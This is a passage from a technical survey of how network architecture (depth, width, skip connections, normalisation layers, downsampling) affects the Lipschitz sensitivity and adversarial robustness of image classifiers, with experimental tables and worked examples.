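### Kent's experiment

Kent's susceptibility ratio is the geometric mean of the gain for adversarial perturbations over many images and perturbation sizes. He uses root-mean-square size instead of Euclidean length, so he divides the sum of squares by the number of entries before taking the root. An image has far more entries than a list of scores, so the ratio is much larger than the Euclidean gain. For 224 × 224 images in three colours and 101 scores, a ratio of 781 would be a Euclidean gain of about 20. The conversion factor is the same for all networks with those input and output sizes,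 so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

The photographs came from Food-101, which covers 101 kinds of dish. The search for each perturbation took five steps. Each step moved the image in a direction that increased the change in the scores, then reset the perturbation to a fixed size. Varying that size by a factor of a thousand left the ratio roughly the same.

Kent built one family of networks as plain chains of convolutional layers, each of which slides a set of small filters over the image. The number of filters, or channels, is the layer's width. Every layer had batch normalisation, which rescales activations across a batch of images. Kent measured the chains twice, first with random weights on random noise and then, after training, on photographs.

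| Layers | Untrained, 32 channels | Untrained, 256 channels | Trained, 32 channels | Trained, 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 579 | 577 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 1.28 | 2,144 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 7.12 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 109 | 92.4 | 3,163 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 96.0 | 48.7 | 2,046 | 2,472 |

Before training, the ratio of the 32-channel networks grew by an average of 18% per layer between 2 and 32 layers, close to the exponential growth that the theory of random networks suggests. Kent did not explain the dip at 64 layers.

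After training, every ratio was far higher, but depth mattered much less. The ratio of the 32-channel networks rose about fivefold between 2 and 32 layers, mostly in the first 8 layers, compared with 146-fold before training. The ratio fell at 64 layers for three of the four widths Kent tested. This levelling-off fits Storm and colleagues' finding that the gain a classifier needs near a class boundary depends on the spacing of the data, not the number of layers.

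Width had little clear effect. Going from 32 to 256 channels changed the trained ratios by at most 21%, and the ratios at the widths in between followed no steady pattern.

The other family was ResNets, which have skip connections. Their trained ratios changed little with depth, at 781 for 18 layers, 893 for 101 and 847 for 152.

Rescaling the scores changes the ratio without changing any decisions, so the ratio needs to be checked against accuracy under attack. Kent found a correlation of −0.911 between the two for an attack of size 0.01. He then estimated a certified radius for networks too large for exact methods by dividing the distance from the scores to the nearest tie by the ratio. He acknowledges that this estimate is too high, because the ratio is an average gain and a certificate needs the largest gain.

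The experiment used one data set and a weak attack. The attack's five steps may miss the worst direction, and may miss it more often in deep networks, which could account for some of the drop at 64 layers. All the networks used batch normalisation, so the results may not carry over to networks without it. ResNets shrink the image and add channels in stages, while Kent's chains shrink it only at the start and keep a constant width, so the gap between the two families can't be attributed to skip connections alone.

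### What a skip connection does to a difference

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. In a residual network, such as a ResNet, each block of a few layers computes $x + g(x)$, so the layers inside the block only have to learn a correction $g$. For two inputs that differ by $\delta$, the difference after the block is

$$\delta + \big[g(x+\delta) - g(x)\big].$$

If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $\varepsilon$, the bracket is at most $\varepsilon\|\delta\|$ long. The block then multiplies the length of the difference by $1+\varepsilon$ at most, and a chain of $L$ blocks multiplies it by at most

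$$(1+\varepsilon)^L.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 50 blocks, the number in a 152-layer ResNet, the limit is about 11.5. If the corrections get smaller as the network gets deeper, so that $\varepsilon = 1/L$, the limit stays below $e \approx 2.72$ at any depth.

For $\varepsilon$ below 1, the difference also keeps at least $(1-\varepsilon)^L$ of its length, which is about 8% for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 50 blocks, so the network cannot erase it completely.

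The difference reaches the upper limit only if every correction points the same way as the difference it acts on. If the corrections point in unrelated directions, each block multiplies the squared length by about $1+\varepsilon^2$, and 50 blocks with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lengthen the difference by only 6%. An ordinary perturbation is likely to behave more like this, but an attacker looks for the direction in which the corrections add up.

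Adding a layer's input to its output raises the limit on the layer's gain from $\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, so the bound does not show that skip connections damp anything. Fifty plain layers with a gain of 0.05 each would wipe out every difference between inputs, including the differences needed to classify the image. Residual networks should therefore be compared with plain networks that do the same job. A plain layer in such a network has to transmit the whole signal through its weights, so its gain in the directions that matter has to be near 1 or higher, and small excesses above 1 compound across layers. A residual block whose learned part outputs zero passes the difference on unchanged.

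Nothing in an ordinary residual network keeps $\varepsilon$ small. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound for 50 blocks is $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$, which is too large to be useful. A few blocks in a standard ResNet also change the size of the signal, and their skip paths have their own weights. The bound explains how a residual network can be deep without greatly amplifying small changes, but only measurement can establish that a particular network does this.

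Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, made the matched comparison that Kent's experiment lacks. They trained pairs of small networks on CIFAR-10 with the same layers and number of weights, but only one network in each pair had skip connections. They then attacked the networks in a single step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the error. The networks with skip connections were generally more accurate under attack, and their advantage grew with depth.

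Part of that advantage arose because the deep plain chains had trouble learning the task at all, which is a separate problem from amplification. Among the wider networks, however, the plain chains with 18 and 24 convolutional layers beat their residual counterparts. Cazenavette and colleagues noticed that those residual networks reached zero training error very quickly and so stopped changing before the stage of training in which robustness usually improved.

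### Width: growing bounds and a constant that need not grow

A wider layer gives a difference more paths to travel along, so we might expect width to increase sensitivity. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, derived a bound of this kind for random weights. If layer $j$ has $h_j$ units and weights of standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

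$$\prod_{j} \left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j.$$

With $\sigma_j$ held fixed, making every layer four times wider doubles every factor. But the usual initialization schemes shrink the weights as layers get wider. With variance $2/h$, the factor for a hidden layer is $2\sqrt{h} \times \sqrt{2/h} = 2\sqrt{2}$ at any width. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) derived the bound for a scheme of this type in *Robustness in deep learning* and found that it grows in proportion to $2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt{m}$ for $L$ layers of width $m$. The $\sqrt{m}$ comes entirely from the output layer, whose weights that scheme does not shrink.

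Even this remaining growth comes from the bounding method. The output layer stretches a difference by $\sqrt{m}$ only if the difference points along the layer's weights. Differences that start in an input with few dimensions can reach only a small share of the $m$ directions in the last hidden layer, and that share is unlikely to include the direction of the output weights.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved upper and lower limits that match up to a constant factor. For a random ReLU network with $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers, one output and no biases, the Lipschitz constant is proportional to

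$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}.$$

Width does not appear in the formula. Its result also differs sharply from that for fifty random linear layers at the edge of chaos, where the largest gain was 11.7 times the typical one. That figure applies when the input has as many dimensions as the layers have units. When the layers are much wider than the input, a change in the input almost certainly cannot produce the directions that the layers stretch most.

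The proof requires layers at least about $dL^6\ln(eL)$ units wide. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and ten hidden layers, that is more than two billion units per layer, before any constant factor. The true requirement may be much lower. If the network has biases, the upper bound that Dirksen and colleagues prove includes a term that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the width, so they have not ruled out a very slow increase with width in that case.

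*Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (Evangelidis and Krahmer, ICML 2026) proves that, for smooth activation functions, the local Lipschitz constant does not grow with width, either at random initialisation or throughout lazy training. In lazy training, the network fits the data while its weights hardly move from their starting values. The paper's upper bound still grows exponentially with depth, as Dirksen and colleagues point out.

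These results are consistent with the bounds that grow with width, because those bounds can be far above the true constant. Measurements do conflict for networks whose weights move far from their initial values during training, and the proofs do not cover those networks.

In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abduweili and Liu (2024) found that the estimated Lipschitz constant of two-layer MNIST classifiers fell slightly with width, from 76.0 at 128 units to 68.9 at 512 units, or 9%. Their formula for random weights gives a 14% drop for the same increase in width. Zhu and colleagues found that the average effect of random perturbations in MNIST networks with 16 to 16,384 units per layer first rose with width and then fell.

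Huang, Wang and colleagues found the opposite in image classifiers after adversarial training (training on adversarially perturbed images). They searched for the largest output change near each test image and averaged the resulting gains. Narrowing the last group of layers lowered the whole network's average gain. Narrowing the first group lowered the gain within that group but not the overall gain. The effect of extra units therefore depends on their location as well as their number.

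### Depth before and after training

Depth has little effect on the sensitivity of the random networks that Dirksen and colleagues analysed. By their formula, a network with fifty hidden layers is about 2.2 times as sensitive as a network with one. The group's earlier paper, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), gave only a weaker upper bound that grew exponentially with depth.

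Zhu and colleagues show that whether depth makes a network more or less sensitive can depend on the starting weights. In their analysis, which covers lazy training and random perturbations, depth makes a ReLU network more sensitive if the initial weight variance is $2/m$ and exponentially less sensitive if it is $1/m$. Their MNIST experiments, with 2 to 10 layers, showed both trends. The lower sensitivity at $1/m$ is of limited use because the signal shrinks along with the perturbation, which reduces the margins at the start of training and makes deep networks hard to train.

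Training seems to create most of the dependence on depth in plain networks. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compared fully connected networks of different depths, with 64 units per layer, on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional analogue of MNIST. After training, both the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant rose with every layer beyond the second, roughly as a power of the depth. Before training, the lower bound did not rise this way.

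Abuduweili and Liu found the same trend in their MNIST networks of 128 units per layer. As depth increased from two to four layers, the estimated constant rose from 76.0 to 102.5 and ordinary accuracy improved from 94.2% to 96.5%. The share of test images they could prove would be classified correctly under any perturbation of length 1 fell from 86.4% to 58.2%. That fall is steep for a 35% rise in the constant, and some of it probably comes from the proof method, interval bound propagation, whose overestimates build up from layer to layer.

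Recent tests outside image recognition also found deeper networks more vulnerable to attack. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared neural networks of different depths on MNIST and on detecting intrusions in computer-network traffic. Under a one-step attack, added layers made the intrusion detectors more vulnerable but had little effect on MNIST, where the size of the perturbation mattered most. The paper's explanation is that an image has so many inputs that even a shallow network is easy to attack, so depth adds little. This is plausible, but the two data sets differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of inputs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extended the intrusion tests to three attacks, several perturbation sizes and several sets of input features. On average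 across these tests, attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks.

### Why deeper residual networks can come out ahead

Studies of adversarially trained residual networks often favour depth, at least in the right part of the network. A WideResNet is a residual network with extra channels, and its blocks are grouped into three stages, each working at a lower image resolution than the one before. Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the number of blocks in each stage and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10.

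The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half as many weights as the standard design with 5, 5 and 5, which ranked 45th. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced accuracy under attack. Removing them from the last stage increased it, but removing that stage entirely lowered it by two percentage points. *RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern in four-stage networks, where the best arrangement was 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks.

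Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained more than 1,200 residual networks adversarially. Neither total depth nor total width alone correlated substantially with robustness. But for a fixed amount of computation, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. Robustness peaked when the number of blocks made up about 70% of the sum of blocks and widening factors (multiples of a base number of channels), and it fell quickly above that share. The 70% figure depends on these units, so it applies only to this family of networks. One network scaled by this rule was more robust than a standard 70-layer design that had 14 times as many weights.

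Kent notes that this preference for depth conflicts with his own results. He added layers at constant width, so his deeper networks were also larger, while Huang, Lu and colleagues reduced width as they added depth. Depth also did very little harm to his ResNets, so its other benefits could still show.

Some of the conflict also comes from how studies measure robustness. Accuracy under attack depends on both how well a network classifies clean images and how well its decisions survive a perturbation. Huang, Wang and colleagues scaled one design from a quarter of its standard width to twice the standard width. Accuracy under attack rose from 50.9% to 55.4%, but accuracy on clean images also rose, from 80.6% to 88.1%. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack was 63% in both cases, so the improvement under attack came from classifying more clean images correctly. Reporting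 only accuracy under attack would make the larger network look more robust, while reporting only gain might make it look worse.

Adversarial training widens the gap between such studies because the network must fit perturbed images as well as clean ones, so extra capacity helps more. *NERO-Net* (2026), which describes a search for robust convolutional designs, points out that earlier studies relied on adversarial training, which makes it difficult to isolate the architecture's effect. Kent trained his networks without adversarial training, so his figures are closer to that effect, although they come from a much weaker attack than the ones used in the large residual-network studies.

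## Normalisation layers

Every network in Kent's experiment contained batch normalisation. Designers add normalisation layers to make deep networks much easier to train, but the layers' effect on sensitivity is disputed. One recent theorem shows that they can amplify small differences exponentially with depth, and another shows that they can damp such differences exponentially.

### What batch and layer normalisation compute

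Networks usually train on small batches of inputs, perhaps 128 images at a time. For each unit, batch normalisation takes the values that the unit produces across the batch, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If training sets $\gamma$ to $\sigma$ and $\beta$ to $\mu$, the layer's output nearly equals its input, so a network can undo the normalisation wherever that helps.

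Layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced in *Layer Normalization*, uses the same formula but takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units of a layer for a single input. The result for one input therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

Normalisation layers are used mainly because they speed up training. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) added batch normalisation to a leading image classifier, which then reached its original accuracy in 7% of the training steps. They believed that the layer helps by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs steady while earlier layers change. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) gave a different explanation, that batch normalisation makes the training loss change less steeply as activations and weights change. This does not imply that the trained network is less sensitive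 to its input.

### Dividing by a small number

Normalisation amplifies a difference when it divides by a number below 1. Suppose a single unit has the values (0.01, 0) across a batch of two inputs. If, for simplicity, we don't subtract the mean and only divide the pair by its length, it becomes (1, 0). Raising the second value by 0.01 gives (0.01, 0.01), which becomes (0.71, 0.71). The normalised pair has changed by about 0.77, a gain of 77. The same rise starting from (10, 0) changes the normalised pair by only 0.001, a gain of 0.1.

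The first input's result fell from 1 to 0.71 even though the input itself did not change. With this form of batch normalisation, changing one image changes the outputs for all the others in the batch.

### The Lipschitz explosion theorem

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that this amplification can compound through the layers. Their networks have no activation functions, and every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Only the normalisation can amplify anything. They show that for every depth $m$ there are orthogonal weights for which the Lipschitz constant of the network is at least

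$$C e^{a m},$$

where $C$ and $a$ are positive and do not depend on the depth.

The proof compares two nearly identical batches, each written as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. The first has columns that are almost parallel but still linearly independent. The second is the nearest matrix with linearly dependent columns, so it is rank-deficient. Rotating a matrix or rescaling its columns cannot raise its rank, so the second batch stays rank-deficient through every layer.

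The first batch can change much more. With a well-chosen rotation, each layer brings the batch's columns closer to perpendicular, by at least a fixed factor on the paper's measure, until they are nearly perpendicular. A matrix with nearly perpendicular columns of length 1 is at least a fixed distance from every rank-deficient matrix, so the two outputs end up at least that far apart. With each extra layer, the two batches can start closer together and still end up that far apart.

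Two batches with two columns each show the effect. The first has columns (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), and the second has two columns of (1, 0), so the batches differ by 0.014. A 45-degree rotation replaces each batch's columns with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The first batch becomes (1.41, 0) and (0, 0.014), which normalisation turns into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second becomes (1.41, 0) and (0, 0), and its column of zeros stays zero after normalisation if the layer includes $\epsilon$. The batches now differ by about 1, a gain of roughly 71.

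A single layer produced all the amplification in that example, which suggests that depth is not essential. If we replace 0.01 with 0.001, the gain is about 700. Without $\epsilon$, one layer's gain has no upper limit. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a learned scale of 1, one layer can amplify by a factor of at most 32, so larger gains require several layers. Soleymani and colleagues write their proof without $\epsilon$ but state that their conclusion still holds with it.

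The proof also guarantees only a modest rate. For two inputs and two units, the gain its constants guarantee is at most $0.71 \times 1.067^m$, or about 18 for 50 layers and 450 for 100. These are lower bounds, and the actual constant can be far larger.

The paper extends the theorem to normalisation with the mean subtracted, to ReLU networks and to layers of any width. It also uses the theorem to construct an attack. A classifier built on such a network can classify an input by a comfortable margin and still change its decision after a perturbation that is exponentially small in the depth.

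This is a worst case for specially chosen weights and inputs. When Soleymani and colleagues measured randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs in the same kind of network, even the 95th percentile of the gain barely grew with depth. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) proved that with orthogonal weights and a batch of linearly independent inputs, the gradients stay bounded at any depth. With independent random weights, the gradients grew exponentially, consistent with the 18% growth per layer that Kent measured in his untrained networks.

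### Noise that adds new directions

The theorem suggests that normalised networks should be most sensitive to perturbations that raise the rank of the input. Soleymani and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers. An image can be treated as a grid of numbers and written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, a few patterns (out of 32 for CIFAR-10) account for most of the total strength.

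They compared four kinds of noise. The first added an independent random value to every pixel, which introduces new patterns. The second changed only the strengths of the patterns already in the image, and so stayed in the image's subspace. The other two added a random offset to each row or to each column. They scaled all four to the same size before clipping the pixels to their valid range. At a noise variance of 0.01, for example, each perturbation of a 28 × 28 image had length 2.8.

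The networks were a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all with batch normalisation. Under same-subspace noise, accuracy, confidence and margins held up to higher noise levels than under the other three kinds, and fewer predictions changed. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the experiments also included matching networks without batch normalisation. The normalised networks often stayed accurate under weak noise and then lost accuracy abruptly past a moderate level, while the others declined more gradually.

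The link between these results and the theorem is weak. Row and column offsets add at most one new pattern to an image, and they often left the paper's measures of rank unchanged or lower, yet they hurt the networks much more than same-subspace noise did. The theorem also concerns the rank of a batch, with a whole input in each row, whereas the experiments measure the rank of one image's pixel grid, and a batch of low-rank images need not be a low-rank batch. A simpler explanation is that strengthening or weakening patterns already present leaves an image easier to recognise than covering it with new ones.

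### Batch statistics and stored statistics

The theorem applies to a network that computes its means and standard deviations from the current batch, as networks do in training. Deployed networks usually work differently. Ioffe and Szegedy recommended replacing the batch statistics after training with fixed averages from the training data, so that the output for an image depends on that image alone. Each unit's value then goes through a fixed linear map, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is

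$$\max_i \frac{|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}},$$

as *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) sets out. The amplification in the theorem cannot occur here, because the layer no longer adjusts its divisor to the batch.

Soleymani and colleagues do not state which statistics their image classifiers used. Standard software switches to stored statistics for testing, so the experiments probably ran in a mode the theorem does not cover.

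A fixed linear map can still amplify small changes. With $\gamma = 1$, a unit whose values had a standard deviation of 0.1 in training gets a gain of 10, and one with a standard deviation of 5 gets a gain of 0.2. Than (2025) proved in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* that when the units' variances are large, normalisation reduces the Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of normalisation layers. Than's analysis of batch normalisation assumes fixed statistics, so it is closer to a deployed network than the explosion theorem is. But it leaves out $\gamma$, and a learned $\gamma$ equal to $\sigma$ cancels the reduction. The two theorems are compatible because Than's concerns division by large standard deviations and the explosion theorem concerns division by small ones, but neither establishes how a particular trained network behaves.

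Limiting a convolutional layer's weights does little to limit a network's gain if $\gamma$ in the next layer can multiply the signal back up. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) therefore presents a method that can limit the combined gain of a convolution and the batch normalisation after it.

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, found that adversarial images shift the values entering a batch normalisation layer, so the stored averages no longer fit them. The extra vulnerability disappeared when they used statistics from the test batch instead, which suggests that the stored statistics caused it. This result is the opposite of what the explosion theorem might lead us to expect. The method needs a large batch, so it is not a practical defence for a system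 that processes one image at a time.

### Networks trained without batch normalisation

Batch normalisation layers usually hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters (Vlaar, 2025, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*), but leaving them out makes a large difference. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained the same networks with and without them. In an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised accuracy on clean images from 87.9% to 88.7%, but lowered it from 79% to 73% under random noise and from 52.9% to 35.7% under adversarial attack.

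Batch normalisation can make even a shallow network more vulnerable to attack. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers, adding a single batch normalisation layer cut accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 98%. Growth through many normalised layers cannot explain this drop, because the network had only one.

The results for random noise and natural changes were mixed. In all four pairs of networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network with batch normalisation did worse under attack, but in three pairs it did better or about equally well under random noise. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet with batch normalisation was more accurate than one without it, by 4.9 percentage points on images with altered contrast and 2.8 points on images with added snow.

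*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) extended the comparison to other kinds of normalisation, including group normalisation, which computes its statistics over groups of units within one input. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each kind, first on clean images and then under adversarial perturbations of length 0.25.

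| Network and data | None | Batch | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 / 34.0 | 93.7 / 28.6 | 92.5 / 28.9 | 92.8 / 26.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 92.6 / 6.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.6 / 28.0 | 76.5 / 19.5 | 71.1 / 17.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 |

Layer and group normalisation process each input separately, yet they reduced robustness about as much as batch normalisation did, so interactions within a batch are unlikely to be the main cause. Benz and colleagues argue that normalisation helps a network learn faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can change. They found that such patterns are hard to learn without normalisation. If they are right, normalisation reduces robustness more by changing what the network learns than by amplifying small differences directly.

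Batch normalisation causes a further problem in adversarial training, because clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, and one set of stored statistics fits neither well. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on both kinds of ImageNet image. Without batch normalisation, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 74.1% on clean images and from 6.2% to 9.4% under a strong combination of attacks. In a smaller network, the average margin, measured in probabilities, grew from 0.32 to 0.47. Their replacement networks also rescale each layer's weights, so the gain does not come purely from removing batch normalisation.

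### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation recomputes its mean and standard deviation for every input, even after training, so it never becomes a fixed linear map. Ignoring $\epsilon$, adding the same amount to every unit's value or doubling all the values leaves the output unchanged. Other differences are multiplied by $\gamma/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the values for that one input. With $\gamma = 1$, differences are cut to a tenth when $\sigma$ is 10, but can be multiplied by about 95 when $\sigma$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$.

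Without $\epsilon$, the gain grows without bound as the spread approaches zero, which led *LipsFormer* (2023) to propose a substitute that doesn't divide by the spread. With $\epsilon$, the Lipschitz constant is finite, but the published bounds on it differ widely. For 768 units, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\gamma = 1$, the formula in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives about 243,000, while Than's bound gives 316.

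Some trained networks can do without the division. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes training four sizes of the language model GPT-2 further until they worked with every layer normalisation removed, with a small, lasting rise in prediction error. A fixed number replaces each input's own spread, much as stored statistics do in batch normalisation. The experiment measured prediction error, not whether the altered models are less sensitive to small changes in their input.

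## Convolutional networks and small shifts of the image

Turning a camera very slightly shifts the picture by about a pixel. A person barely notices, but many pixel values near edges change from bright to dark, so the shift is a large perturbation in Euclidean length. Designers of image networks tried to build architectures whose output doesn't change under such shifts, mainly by using convolution.

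### What convolution was meant to guarantee

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, at every position in the image, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere. If the image moves by one pixel, the layer's grid of outputs, called its feature map, also moves by one pixel. This property is called shift-equivariance. Averaging the feature map over all positions then gives a number that does not change when the image moves, apart from effects at the image's border, which is called shift-invariance.

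Fukushima, who designed an early network of this kind in the 1980s, made this argument explicitly, as Azulay and Weiss (2018) recount in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* Training gave a second reason for confidence, because networks are usually trained on randomly placed crops of each photograph, which show the same object in many positions.

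Full-size feature maps take a lot of computation, however, so networks shrink them along the way. One method is to move the filters more than one pixel at a time. The step size is called the stride, and a stride of 2 halves the map's height and width. Another method is pooling, which replaces each small window with its largest value (max-pooling) or its average.

### How downsampling breaks it

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example. Max-pooling with a window of two and a stride of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place, with the first value moved to the end, changes it to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The same pooling then gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so the average output doubles from 0.5 to 1.

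Pooling damped the change here. Four inputs changed by 1, a difference of length 2, and two outputs changed by 1, a difference of length 1.41, so the gain was 0.71. The output still changed, so a small Lipschitz constant does not make a network invariant to shifts.

Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps to locate the fault. The first step takes the maximum at every position, with a stride of 1, and gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, a row that shifts with the input. The second step keeps every other value, which gives either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on the shift.

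Signal engineers call this aliasing. By the sampling theorem, regular samples capture a signal fully only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Faster variations show up in the samples as false slower ones, which is why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards.

A shift by exactly the stride does no harm, since it only moves the output by one position, from 0, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 0, 1, 0. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows that the accuracy of VGG-type networks peaks when the shift is a multiple of the pooling stride and dips in between. Each further layer with a stride of 2 doubles the spacing of the harmless shifts. After five such layers the spacing is 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, so only one shift in 1,024 is sure to be harmless.

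### Blurring before downsampling

The standard fix is to blur the signal with a low-pass filter, which removes the fast variations, before discarding samples. In max-pooling, Zhang puts the blur between taking the maximum and discarding samples. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and repeats. Keeping every other value gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for one position of the input and 0.75 throughout for the other. The average is 0.75 in both cases.

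The same change works for convolutions with a stride. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised the share of images that got the same label at two random positions from 89.2% to 91.3%, and it raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. Doubling the number of layers had raised the share of matching labels by only 0.6 points. The blurred network also held up better under most kinds of noise, blur and simulated weather that Zhang tested.

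The improvement is modest because the layers after the blur can reintroduce fast variations. Azulay and Weiss illustrate this with a single spike of height 1, blurred with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and sampled at every other position. The samples are 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the spike and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next. Both add up to 8, so the blur has kept the sum the same when the spike moves. But if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros, while the second keeps a 1. Whether blurring makes a network insensitive to shifts therefore depends on the network's learned weights and biases.

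*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) also treats the activation function as a source of aliasing. It replaces the usual function with a polynomial, because a polynomial of degree $d$ raises the highest frequency $B$ in a signal to at most $dB$. The layer first resamples the signal $(d+1)/2$ times more finely, which gives a sampling rate of $(d+1)B$. At that rate, a frequency of $dB$ falsely appears at $(d+1)B - dB = B$, so aliasing doesn't affect frequencies below $B$, and a low-pass filter removes the rest. This makes the network exactly invariant to shifts in which pixels leaving one side of the image reappear on the other.

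### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a shift chosen in advance rather than searching for a harmful one. When they moved a crop of the photograph by one pixel diagonally, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers changed their label for 5% to 14% of the images. When they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed for 11% to 29%.

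Azulay and Weiss trace the difference to the training photographs, in which the object is usually large and central. A network can fit these photographs by learning to ignore shifts only in similar images. Sensitivity was close to zero for test images that closely resembled training images and approached 30% for the least similar ones. Zhang's blurred networks showed the same pattern, with changes for up to 20% of unusual images. The only complete fix they found was to remove downsampling. On the small CIFAR-10 images, this gave perfect invariance to shifts at about the same accuracy, but it requires too much computation for large photographs.

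Newer networks have reduced the problem but not removed it. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image. A one-pixel move drops a column of pixels at one edge and adds a new one at the other. The table gives the percentage of images affected by a one-pixel shift. The last column is about the network's internal description of the image, which other systems often reuse. It shows how often the shift changed which of 1,300 pictures of the same class had the most similar description.

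| Network | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Nearest picture changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L (modern convolutional) | 2.1 | 5.7 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP (trained on images with captions) | 5.6 | 14.6 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 (vision transformer) | 2.4 | 6.6 | 37.6 |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10.2 |

The last column is a strict test, since pictures of one class can be nearly tied for most similar. The alias-free network did best, but its exact guarantee does not cover shifts that bring new pixels into view. Shifman and Weiss also propose a fix that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible smaller crop of the image, and the network processes only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually scores highest. For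 DINOv2, this cut the figure in the last column from 37.6% to 5.3% and lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

### Patches in vision transformers

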